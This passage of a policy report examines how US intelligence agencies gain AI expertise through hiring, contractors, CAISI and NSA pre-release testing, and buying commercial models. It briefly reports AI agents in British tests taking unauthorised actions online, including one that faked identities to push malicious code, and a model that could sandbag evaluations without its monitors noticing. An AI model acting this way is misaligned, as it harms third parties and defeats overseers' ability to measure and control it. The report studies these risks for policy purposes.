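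A serious drawback of the personnel act is that it excludes for-profit companies, even public benefit corporations such as Anthropic. An agency could use the act to borrow an evaluator from METR or a professor who studies attacks on AI models, but not the company engineer who trained a particular model.

A lender such as a university or nonprofit can also end an assignment at any time, and in a crisis it may need its expert as badly as the government does. One academic told LawAI that colleagues can have trouble getting leave for such work even in ordinary times. Still, an assignment can last two years and be extended for up to two more, and the law puts few limits on what the visiting expert may do. For the ongoing work of assessing foreign AI, an assignment may suit an agency better than an appointment that can be made quickly but ends after two months.

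### Reservists

In June 2025 the Army swore in four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in a new unit, Detachment 201, to advise it on adopting technology. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, and they kept their civilian careers. The unit has no intelligence role. Executives at that level know their companies' plans, but they may know less than a working researcher about why a training run failed.

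Trump's AI National Security Strategic Reserve would offer part-time service to a larger group of volunteers, who would keep their jobs in industry and advise the Pentagon during emergencies. OPM had until 3 October 2026 to "initiate efforts to establish" the reserve, a requirement it could meet by doing very little. On 1 December OPM published a draft recruitment site, scout.gov, and quickly took it down. *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (Wolfram, 2026) relied on a Washington Sun report about the site. A spokesperson said staff had published the draft by mistake. According to the site, OPM was still working with ethics officials on conflict-of-interest rules. Two months after the deadline, OPM had a recruitment plan but had apparently not begun recruiting.

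LawAI had recommended a reserve whose members would get their clearances before any crisis, train together, and receive pay and job protection like those of military reservists. According to Wolfram, the draft site called for people who already had clearances. If OPM keeps that rule, the reserve will avoid the long wait for clearances but draw on a much smaller pool, probably with many defence contractors and few frontier researchers.

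Members would be on call to help officials understand "where advanced models are reliable, where they fail", which is close to what an intelligence analyst needs to know. But Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists argued, in comments that Wolfram reports, that temporary outside advisers are only a "band aid".

### Contractors

An agency that already has a contract for AI work can sometimes change what the contractor does. One expert told LawAI that many intelligence contracts let the agency change the task if needed for its mission. Otherwise, the agency can agree on terms with several firms in advance and place orders as needs arise. Setting this up usually takes several months or more, but LawAI's interviewees estimated that each order then takes weeks, or at most a month or two.

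Contractors can pay more than the civil service, and the government pays for their clearances. A first Top Secret clearance costs more than $5,000. LawAI considers federally funded research centres the most accessible source of help in the near term. These centres, some of which are run by organisations such as RAND and MITRE, already work for the government and employ many citizens with clearances.

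Federal rules require an agency to have enough expertise of its own to evaluate a contractor's work and come up with alternatives. Only officials may exercise the government's discretion. An agency without AI specialists therefore cannot safely rely on contractors for AI expertise, because nobody on its staff could tell whether a report on a Chinese model, for example, was any good.

### Workforce cuts

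The administration has been cutting the agencies while it recruits, with 2,000 jobs gone at the NSA and a cut of more than 40% at ODNI. In May 2025, the Washington Post reported a plan to cut about 1,200 CIA posts over several years, partly by hiring fewer people.

Defense News quotes more detailed GAO figures for the Pentagon. The Pentagon's civilian workforce fell from 778,188 in December 2024 to 695,248 in January 2026, a drop of nearly 11%. It had lost 27,153 technical employees by the end of 2025, although OPM defines technical work broadly. These figures probably leave out the NSA and the Pentagon's other main intelligence agencies, whose staff OPM does not normally include in its public data.

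Totals like these do not show how many AI specialists left. But most people who left the federal government did so voluntarily, and those with skills that companies want can leave most easily. Elizabeth Linos, a Harvard professor cited by UA.News, thinks that mass cuts and unstable jobs may also discourage the young people whom OPM hopes to attract.

### Conflicts of interest and the revolving door

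AI researchers often own shares or options in the company they work for. Federal criminal law bars officials from participating personally and substantially in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of an outside employer. Ethics officials treat stock-based pay as a potential conflict as soon as someone receives it, even before it vests. Officials also generally cannot accept outside pay for their government work. After leaving government, they can never represent anyone before it on a specific matter, such as a contract, in which they played a substantial part.

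People expected to serve no more than 130 days a year can become special government employees, who can keep an outside salary. According to OPM's draft site, members of the Strategic Reserve would probably have this status. They would still have to stay out of matters that affect their own finances, and officials said members would never advise on matters tied to their employers. That restriction is sensible, but it could keep the person who best understands a faulty model from helping to investigate it. Dan Meyer, a lawyer at the firm Tully Rinckey, told the Washington Sun that unpaid service of this kind "has been tried, and it has been difficult".

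These conflict-of-interest rules fit contracts better than intelligence judgements. An OpenAI shareholder who helps an agency choose between OpenAI and Anthropic has an obvious conflict. A shareholder who writes that Chinese laboratories are only three months behind may have one too, because a close race helps American developers argue for government support and light regulation. But such a general assessment may not legally count as a "particular matter", in which case the rules may not apply. The agency would then have to guard against bias itself, for instance by asking a specialist with no stake in the industry to review the draft.

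People have moved between government and AI companies. Nakasone, who announced the NSA's AI Security Center in 2023, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, about four months after leaving the agency. In November 2026 OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, who was secretary of the Army when it created Detachment 201. Business Standard's *Why OpenAI has hired ex-US Army secretary Dan Driscoll for 'security' role* says his job includes helping OpenAI's teams understand what security institutions need. In the other direction, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety at the AI Safety Institute in 2024.

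Such moves are arguably the main way that knowledge of frontier AI reaches the government. Researchers know much that they never write down, such as which shortcuts work, how far to trust an internal test score and what a training run looks like when it starts to go wrong. Someone with that experience can read a Chinese laboratory's technical paper and notice what is missing. LawAI also argues that the most current expertise usually belongs to people who work at the frontier.

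But someone who moves from a developer to an agency brings that knowledge only once, and confidentiality agreements may limit what they can share. METR's evaluators learned a lot about Anthropic's unreleased models in eleven weeks of access, without leaving METR. Such access can continue after a former employee's knowledge is out of date, but an agency still needs someone who can interpret what the company shows it, and hiring from developers probably helps most with that.

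The agencies benefit less when people leave government for AI companies. Nakasone and Driscoll can explain to OpenAI how security officials think and what their institutions buy, but the agencies do not learn about AI from their departure. An official who hopes to work for a developer may also treat it leniently. The criminal law applies when the official is negotiating for a job there, but not when the official only hopes for one.

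### Training existing staff

Agencies can train their existing analysts without waiting for clearances or competing with AI companies' salaries. In NSPM-11, Trump told the DNI and the secretary of war to develop and implement an AI for National Security Curriculum by 3 October 2026. The curriculum should teach staff to use AI systems within the rules and help them "maintain literacy on the current AI frontier", including what the technology can do, where it fails and what it means for national security.

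An ordinary course on using an approved chatbot could meet the first aim. The second would take more work, because teachers would have to keep rewriting the material and hear from people who see new models early. Trump did not ask for a public report on the curriculum, although elsewhere in the same section he provided for officials to publish a security strategy and testing methods. Enrolment figures alone would be weak evidence that the teaching worked. A more useful test would be whether analysts who had taken the course could tell a plausible claim about the cost of training a model from an implausible one.

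A very good course could teach a China analyst which questions to ask someone who has trained a large model, but it will not give the analyst the same experience.

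## Government testing of AI models before release

Officials can learn some things about a model only by testing it themselves, and they need to do so before others can use it to have time to prepare for its effects. In Executive Order 14409, President Trump invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other outside users receive them. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of hacking ability. Developers can decline, and the White House has not made public the rules for those that accept.

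### Testing before the 2026 order

President Biden's memorandum NSM-25, issued in October 2024, divided the testing among agencies. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, was to deal with developers and run voluntary tests of their models before and after release. The NSA's AI Security Center was to build fast, classified tests of whether a model could help someone carry out cyberattacks, and the Energy Department was to do the same for nuclear and radiological dangers. Companies would deal mainly with a civilian office that could not punish them, and the agencies with relevant secrets could use that knowledge to write harder tests.

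The institute had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic two months earlier, in August 2024. These let it "receive access to major new models" before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and other frontier developers had no such agreements.

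The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 but kept its main task. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes that task as testing models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit Trump's AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American frontier developer now took part, though Meta was not among the five companies with agreements.

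By then the administration was already considering a stronger measure. In April Anthropic had withheld its Mythos Preview model because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws. The model helped prompt the White House to consider a formal review process, according to Gold (2026) in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*. Trump called off a first signing ceremony because he did not want the government to slow innovation, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The draft he rejected would have given the government 90 days with a model, Tom's Hardware reported when he signed the shorter version in June.

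The final order also specifies that the commerce secretary will work through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the technical agency that houses CAISI. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) found no such wording in the earlier draft. The added wording gives the civilian testers a role in the process, though only as advisers.

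### How CAISI tests models

CAISI tests AI models before and after release and does related research. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. If a tester asks an ordinary commercial model to write an attack on a bank's software, the model will probably refuse. The refusal is evidence about the safeguards, but it doesn't show whether the model could have written the attack. Users sometimes find ways around safeguards, and a thief who stole the model's parameters could remove many of them with further training. To find out how much damage the model could do in those cases, testers need a version that tries to answer.

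CAISI draws on specialists from across the government through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it convenes. They give CAISI regular feedback and may take part in its evaluations. A weapons scientist from the Energy Department, for example, can tell whether a model's answer contains hard-to-find information or only repeats a textbook. CAISI's agreements with developers also allow testing in classified settings. The NSA was a founding member of the taskforce in November 2024, so an intelligence agency can get some experience of an unreleased model without a separate agreement with its developer. NIST lists a better government understanding of "the state of international AI competition" among the purposes of the agreements, and CAISI also tests Chinese models. There is no public information on how often intelligence specialists take part or whether the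 results reach analysts of foreign AI.

CAISI's main weakness is its size. Jessica Ji of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Gold that it lacks the staff and computing power of the large companies. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. By either estimate, the United States spends far less than Britain on testing frontier models, even though it has most of the companies that develop them.

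Transformer also notes that OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, so their absence from these documents is weak evidence about the quality of its work.

CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and NIST's head has since also served as acting director. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Intelligence agencies can presumably still read them, but outside specialists can no longer check CAISI's methods, and a small office under pressure could use their help finding mistakes.

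### The process in EO 14409

In the third section of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump assigned the new process to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks. They had 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to carry out their tasks, and had to consult the Commerce Department and several White House officials.

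They first had to develop a classified benchmarking process to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides whether a model has reached it, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The director doesn't have to consult the Commerce Department, although it advises on the design of the tests. Commerce's CAISI therefore has no guaranteed say in the decision, despite its experience with unreleased models.

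A developer may ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold. The order does not specify what the developer must hand over when it asks. Presumably the NSA needs some access to the model, or at least the company's own test results. The government can share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so it can also withhold them.

If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The period ends when these partners get the model. The public may have to wait longer, although press accounts often describe the period as 30 days before public release. The developer and the government choose the partners together. The purpose is to let companies that run critical infrastructure strengthen their defences. A power company, for instance, could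 use the model to find and repair flaws in its own systems before criminals have an equally good tool.

A developer takes a large risk by sharing an unreleased model, because a thief could copy years of work in a single file. The order makes access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about several companies' models could attract attackers. It also expects participating companies to face more probing questions about how they designed and trained their models. The answers could be more useful to an intelligence agency than the test scores, but limits on use might prevent the agency from applying what it learns to other work, such as judging how far behind a Chinese laboratory is.

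Trump added that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. Just Security argued that he could not lawfully have created such a requirement without invoking an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. The order provided no new money, so the agencies have to pay for the work from existing appropriations.

### The framework since August 2026

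The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, which many observers had expected to read. An official said the administration would not share a document with everyone just because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

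Officials presented the framework to a selected group of companies the next day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported parts of it, citing people briefed on the meetings. They said the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. The order, by contrast, uses only hacking ability to determine whether a model qualifies. "National security risks" could extend the review to biological weapons, or it could be a loose description of the same hacking threshold.

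The sources said the government would keep the models in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Recent accidents show why isolation matters. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* reports that AI agents in British government tests took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. One agent created false identities and pressed the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The British testers had deliberately given the agents internet access, which a classified network would not provide.

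Another reported rule is that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own staff, but it could mean government employees. The difference matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to volunteer. Limiting government employees' access is an ordinary precaution, but limiting the developer's staff could deprive the company of internal use for up to a month, when its best model may be doing much of its research.

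Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This timing helps in deciding whether hospitals and banks need time to prepare, because an early version may behave differently from the one customers will get. It is less useful for warning, because an agency that sees only nearly finished models learns what is coming next month but little about the research that will produce later models.

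OpenAI is the clearest known case of participation. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the administration had reviewed the company's Astra model and called the review a "productive process". He said the process was voluntary, "But we of course did it." OpenAI released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra, its first to reach the level of hacking ability that the company calls Critical. Altman did not say how long the review took or what it found. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which summarizes the company's safety testing, does not mention the federal review.

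Other companies may have submitted models without announcing it. CBS News points out that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or even confirm that a review took place. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many developers take part, or whether a review has ever changed a model or delayed its release.

More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to models. Companies also had practical complaints. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that firms that missed the briefing might not volunteer because they knew too little about the terms. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is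 an incumbent advantage* (2026) emphasises that officials mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. Perhaps only the leading developers have models near the threshold now, but a smaller company that expects to reach it next year also needs to plan.

Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished by 13 October, and asks whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Axios had earlier reported, in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), that it was unclear whether any foreign government could count as a trusted partner. Restricting such sharing could also hurt American agencies, because the British institute's tests have found problems, probably in part thanks to its larger budget.

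The White House accord of late September does not give the government access to any AI model. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump and six companies agreed on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX met officials on 3 December to set dates for these measures. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), an external auditor and an internal monitoring team are due by the end of December, and minimum standards and a board committee's review by the end of January 2027. The auditors could eventually produce evidence that the agencies would like to see, but they will work for the companies.

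### Open-weight models

The framework excludes open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. According to Axios, it explicitly states that nothing in it should be read as restricting these models after release. On the day officials told developers about the exclusion, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said at a conference that the administration wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice. Officials also told companies that they were considering adding open-weight models later, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

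The case for testing before release is in one respect stronger for open-weight models than for closed ones. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, and users can remove its safeguards themselves. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can change its safeguards or switch it off, as Anthropic did with two models in June.

Nolan notes that the exclusion covers the releases that worry Washington most, those of the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. But those companies would be very unlikely to submit their models to the NSA under any rules. The exclusion affects American open-weight developers more. They avoid a possible delay, though some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

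When an open-weight model is released without government testing beforehand, intelligence agencies lose less than the public does. They can download the model on the day of its release and test it as thoroughly as they like, without asking anyone or accepting limits on what they do with the results. But they lose the time to prepare before everyone else has it.

### Who should lead the testing

In May 2026 NIST described CAISI as the industry's primary contact in government for testing commercial AI. In June Trump gave the NSA's director the decision on covered frontier models and told the agency's AI Security Center to work with companies on security. The two roles are compatible in principle, since a developer could let CAISI test for biological risks while the NSA tests for hacking. But a company with only a few people who can explain a new model will not want to repeat the same work for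 both.

Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, has argued for giving early access to the agency with the best technical ability. For hacking, that is probably the NSA, because its specialists know which flaws foreign intelligence services already exploit and can tell whether a model has found something new. CAISI may be better for judging models more generally. Transformer credits it with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, and it has worked with the developers since 2024.

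The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It protects American networks but also breaks into foreign ones, and it already uses Mythos in its operations. A model that finds hundreds of unknown flaws is useful to the NSA as long as some of those flaws stay unfixed. Companies with many foreign customers may also prefer to tell them that a standards agency, rather than one that intercepts messages, tested their model.

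OpenAI has asked policymakers for more money and support for CAISI. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill that would put oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership, told reporters that this oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Her argument is weakened a little by the fact that CAISI is a civilian office and has stopped publishing. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear political interference with CAISI's findings, while others hope that the White House connection will bring it more attention and money. CAISI also has no permanent basis in law, so the administration can change its role without asking Congress.

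Technical advice may matter less than either side of this dispute assumes. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led the company to withdraw both. CAISI had apparently tested the model days earlier, but Transformer attributes the decision to competition among senior officials, business leaders and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks to influence the president, in which the tests mattered little.

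The same episode made many people doubt that the new process was voluntary. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but argues that it is an implicit threat to every developer. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, also sees de facto licensing in the new framework.

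These cases came before the framework was finished, and both companies had their own reasons to cooperate. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it promised the government more collaboration on pre-release testing, which it may have wanted anyway. Still, the fear of a ban could limit what the agencies learn. A developer that expects a frank disclosure to delay its product will be tempted to answer only the questions it is asked, and might submit its model as late as possible. Officials would then have formal access but fewer informal conversations in which researchers say what surprised them.

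Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objects to the designation itself. In a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), he wrote that a company can refuse to hand over its model, but that the NSA decides on the designation "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest." The order provides no appeal. The NSA would have trouble testing an unreleased model without the developer's help, so a designation against a company's wishes is more likely after release. The order attaches no penalty to the designation, but customers or other agencies that heard of it could treat the model as dangerous.

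The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director has authority over both the standard and its application, so nobody outside the process could catch a technical error. It proposes that federally funded research centres with secure facilities, such as MITRE's, assess the evaluations. These centres do not depend on money from AI developers, though they depend on the Pentagon. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, so that a hospital or bank can tell whether it is eligible for early access.

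The government could also publish the threshold but keep the tests secret. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy 2026) points out that export-control rules have published thresholds for decades, such as the length of an encryption key or the speed of a processor, so that companies know whether the rules apply. This is harder for AI because hacking ability has no unit of measurement, and a developer may not know what its model can do until it has tested it. But the NSA could describe the threshold in words, as OpenAI does for its Critical level. A model at that level can, with suitable tools, discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them largely on its own. A similar description from the NSA would help companies plan while telling foreign hackers very little.

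### What intelligence agencies can learn from a hacking benchmark

Public tests of hacking ability usually give a model programs with hidden flaws, or a simulated company network, and measure how far it gets. The NSA's tests may be similar but harder. The agency has good reasons to keep the tasks secret, because developers could otherwise train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the choice of tasks might reveal which defences the NSA can beat.

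Test results can give an agency early warning of what foreign hackers may soon be able to do. Suppose an American model can break into a type of network that no earlier model could, and Chinese developers are about six months behind. The NSA then has roughly six months to help the owners of such networks secure them, or less if someone steals the model. The results also give analysts a baseline for judging a foreign model they obtain, if they can run the same tests on it.

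A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because a model that fails to break into the network may still be capable of it. The testers may have given it poor tools or too little time, a skilled hacker might get more out of it, or the model might have held back. OpenAI found that when researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without the monitors noticing. OpenAI's other tests suggested that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions, so the finding is more a warning about future tests than evidence that the model deceived anyone. Thirty days is not long for a government team to rule out such explanations, especially if several developers submit models in the same month.

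A benchmark can also miss abilities that nobody thought to include. For example, a test of whether a model can break into a network may reveal little about whether it can find a weakness in the mathematics that protects the network. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, which is how the government learned of them. The three offices had assessed the discoveries with the companies and saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

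Biological and chemical weapons are a clearer omission from the order. A model could be only average at hacking and still give excellent advice on growing a dangerous virus. CAISI tests for such risks under its own agreements, with help from other agencies. But a model that is dangerous only in biology would not meet the order's threshold, so the 30-day offer and the choice of trusted partners would not apply to it unless the unpublished framework goes further than the order.

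Automated AI research may be the most important omission from government testing for agencies trying to avoid technological surprise. A model that designs and runs AI experiments could shorten the time before the next advance, which would change forecasts of what rivals might do. Hacking scores give some indication of this ability, because hacking and AI research both require long stretches of good programming. But they would not show whether the model chooses promising experiments or how much faster its developer now works. METR needed eleven weeks of access to Anthropic to estimate the speedup, and its estimate was still uncertain.

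The timing of the offer creates another gap, because access begins up to 30 days before a planned release to outside partners. A developer that uses a model only for its own research may never plan such a release, so nothing would prompt it to offer the model. It could still ask the NSA about a model under development, but would have little reason to.

It is also unclear who in the intelligence community sees the results. The order gives the NSA's director the central role and allows coordination with other agencies, but it does not name the DNI or the CIA. The testers are likely to be hacking specialists, and the analysts who write about Chinese AI may work for a different agency. If nondisclosure terms keep the results with the testers, those analysts could still be relying on old public scores to compare foreign laboratories with American ones.

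## Learning by buying, investing in and using commercial models

Under EO 14409 the government gets a model for at most 30 days before outside partners do. An agency that buys a model can study it for as long as the contract lasts, and can try it on secret material that outside testers may never see. In late August 2026 Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in Bethesda, Maryland, "We want access to all the models". He did not name the companies involved or say whether any had shared an unreleased model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* explains that "access" could mean using a company's service, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving a model to test the security of classified networks. These arrangements differ in what the agency can learn and who can cut off its access.

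### What each form of access reveals

The simplest arrangement is for staff to use the company's own service, much as a business customer would. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached federal customers this way in August, a month after its public release. An agency learns how the model behaves in roughly the form everyone else uses, including the foreign hackers the agency follows. But staff can't enter classified information, so they can't test whether the model can interpret intercepted Chinese military messages.

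The developer also keeps control of its own service. The commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's model, has safeguards that detect activity the company considers harmful and sometimes intervene. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that this version refused some prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in Anthropic's later dispute with the Pentagon.

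Analysts can use secret material with a model that runs on a classified network. Anthropic said in June 2024 that it was the first AI company to put frontier models on such networks, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. Anthropic can see little of how these models are used, according to Lin's order. Software gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't read the scores. An agency can therefore learn how well a model works on its hardest problems without telling the company what those problems are, but the company can't explain failures it never hears about.

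The NSA has plenty of material for such trials. David Imbordino, the head of its cybersecurity directorate, said in September 2026 that the agency was looking at how AI could sort far more of the data it collects, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. The agency could, for instance, check whether a model given last year's intercepts finds what analysts eventually found, which neither a public benchmark nor a developer can show.

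A classified copy also needs computers on the classified network. In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's latest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others. Anthropic's Mythos could run on older chips, which supposedly made it the only short-term option for the NSA's classified networks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. The Next Web's *The US blacklisted Anthropic as a security threat* adds that the White House had approved a secret emergency request for $9 billion for classified data centres. Until those are built, the NSA may lack the machines to run "all the models", even if it gets permission to use them.

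Company engineers who work on site can pass on knowledge that does not come with the software. The Financial Times reported in June that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the NSA to adapt Mythos and support its use. It is unclear whether they take part in live hacking operations or only help with setup (Paganini, 2026, *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*). They can tell NSA staff whether a failure comes from the model or from the way someone set it up, which a low test score alone won't show. They may also mention which weaknesses the company expects to fix soon. But their job is to make one company's product work, they presumably owe that company confidentiality, and they learn a good deal about what the NSA wants.

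### Early investment through In-Q-Tel

The CIA helped create In-Q-Tel in 1999 as an independent nonprofit that invests in young companies whose technology the intelligence agencies might use. Agencies describe their problems in unclassified terms, and In-Q-Tel's staff look for companies working on them. When they invest, they usually also pay the company to adapt its product for an agency.

In-Q-Tel's staff learn much of what they know before they invest. They have to question many companies to choose one, so they hear which approaches have already failed and what founders are attempting years before there is a product to buy. An investor can also ask about finances and plans that a customer would not see. An agency's engineers can then check the founders' claims as they adapt the product. In 2003 In-Q-Tel invested in Keyhole, a small company that made three-dimensional mapping software,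 and the agencies were soon using the software for the war in Iraq. Google bought Keyhole in 2004 and turned the software into Google Earth.

This method works much less well for frontier developers. In-Q-Tel's investments have typically been a few million dollars or less, and Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. Investing a few million dollars in a company that large would not give In-Q-Tel access to its planning meetings. In-Q-Tel is better placed to learn from smaller companies that design chips, secure models or sell training data. A data supplier, for example, may know which skills developers want their next models to have, though its contracts may stop it from telling an investor.

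Gabbard's attempt to put In-Q-Tel under ODNI's management in spring 2026 was partly a dispute about who benefits from this knowledge. The CIA and the other critics whom Defense One mentioned have a point about the firm's independence, because founders may speak more freely to an investor than to a government office. ODNI has a reasonable complaint if what In-Q-Tel hears about AI stays mostly at the CIA. But ODNI could get much of that information by asking for regular reports, without managing the firm.

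### The procurement rules in NSPM-11

In NSPM-11, Trump blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". The memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies until 3 October 2026 to revise their purchasing so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several companies. By the same date, senior officials were to start joint exchanges of data and models that staff on different classified networks could use. A small agency might then try a model that a larger one had already bought.

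Having several vendors helps an agency learn as well as bargain. When one company's model misreads an intercepted message, the fault probably lies in that product if two other companies' models read the message correctly, and in the current technology if they misread it too.

US Cyber Command had already begun to build systems that let operators switch models. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, said operators should be able to switch even to "an open-source made-in-China model", according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to put AI on its classified networks. Guldogan (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to avoid "vendor lock", or dependence on a supplier that is hard to replace. Harris and Cho count eight companies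 rather than seven, but neither count includes Anthropic.

Bringing in a new company can still take a long time. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon cleared it to support Top Secret projects. Agencies can save time by getting a new company's model through a cloud company that already has clearance, but then they have less direct contact with the people who built it.

Trump also required officials to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that staff depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. An agency can come close to this by running a copy on its own computers, but it would be very hard to achieve with a service on the developer's computers, because the developer can switch it off. The rule therefore favours installed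 copies. These become outdated unless someone keeps replacing them, which makes it harder to meet Trump's other aim of giving staff the newest models without delay.

Agency heads must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The rule also applies to subcontractors. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year, but must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. The permitted reasons include testing and exchanging threat information, so an agency could keep studying a company's model after it stopped relying on that company for operations.

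Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reads the termination clause as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The clause itself does not mention usage limits. A contractual limit on use is different from a technical means of blocking it, but an official could argue that either one lets a company "prevent use" of a system. The memorandum gives agency heads wide discretion to decide.

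Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, sees the rules as a way to manage a dependence the government did not choose. He writes in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, co-written with Michael Horowitz, that the United States is among the largest customers of a technology it "cannot replicate". Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks how the country benefits if it loses the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

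### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

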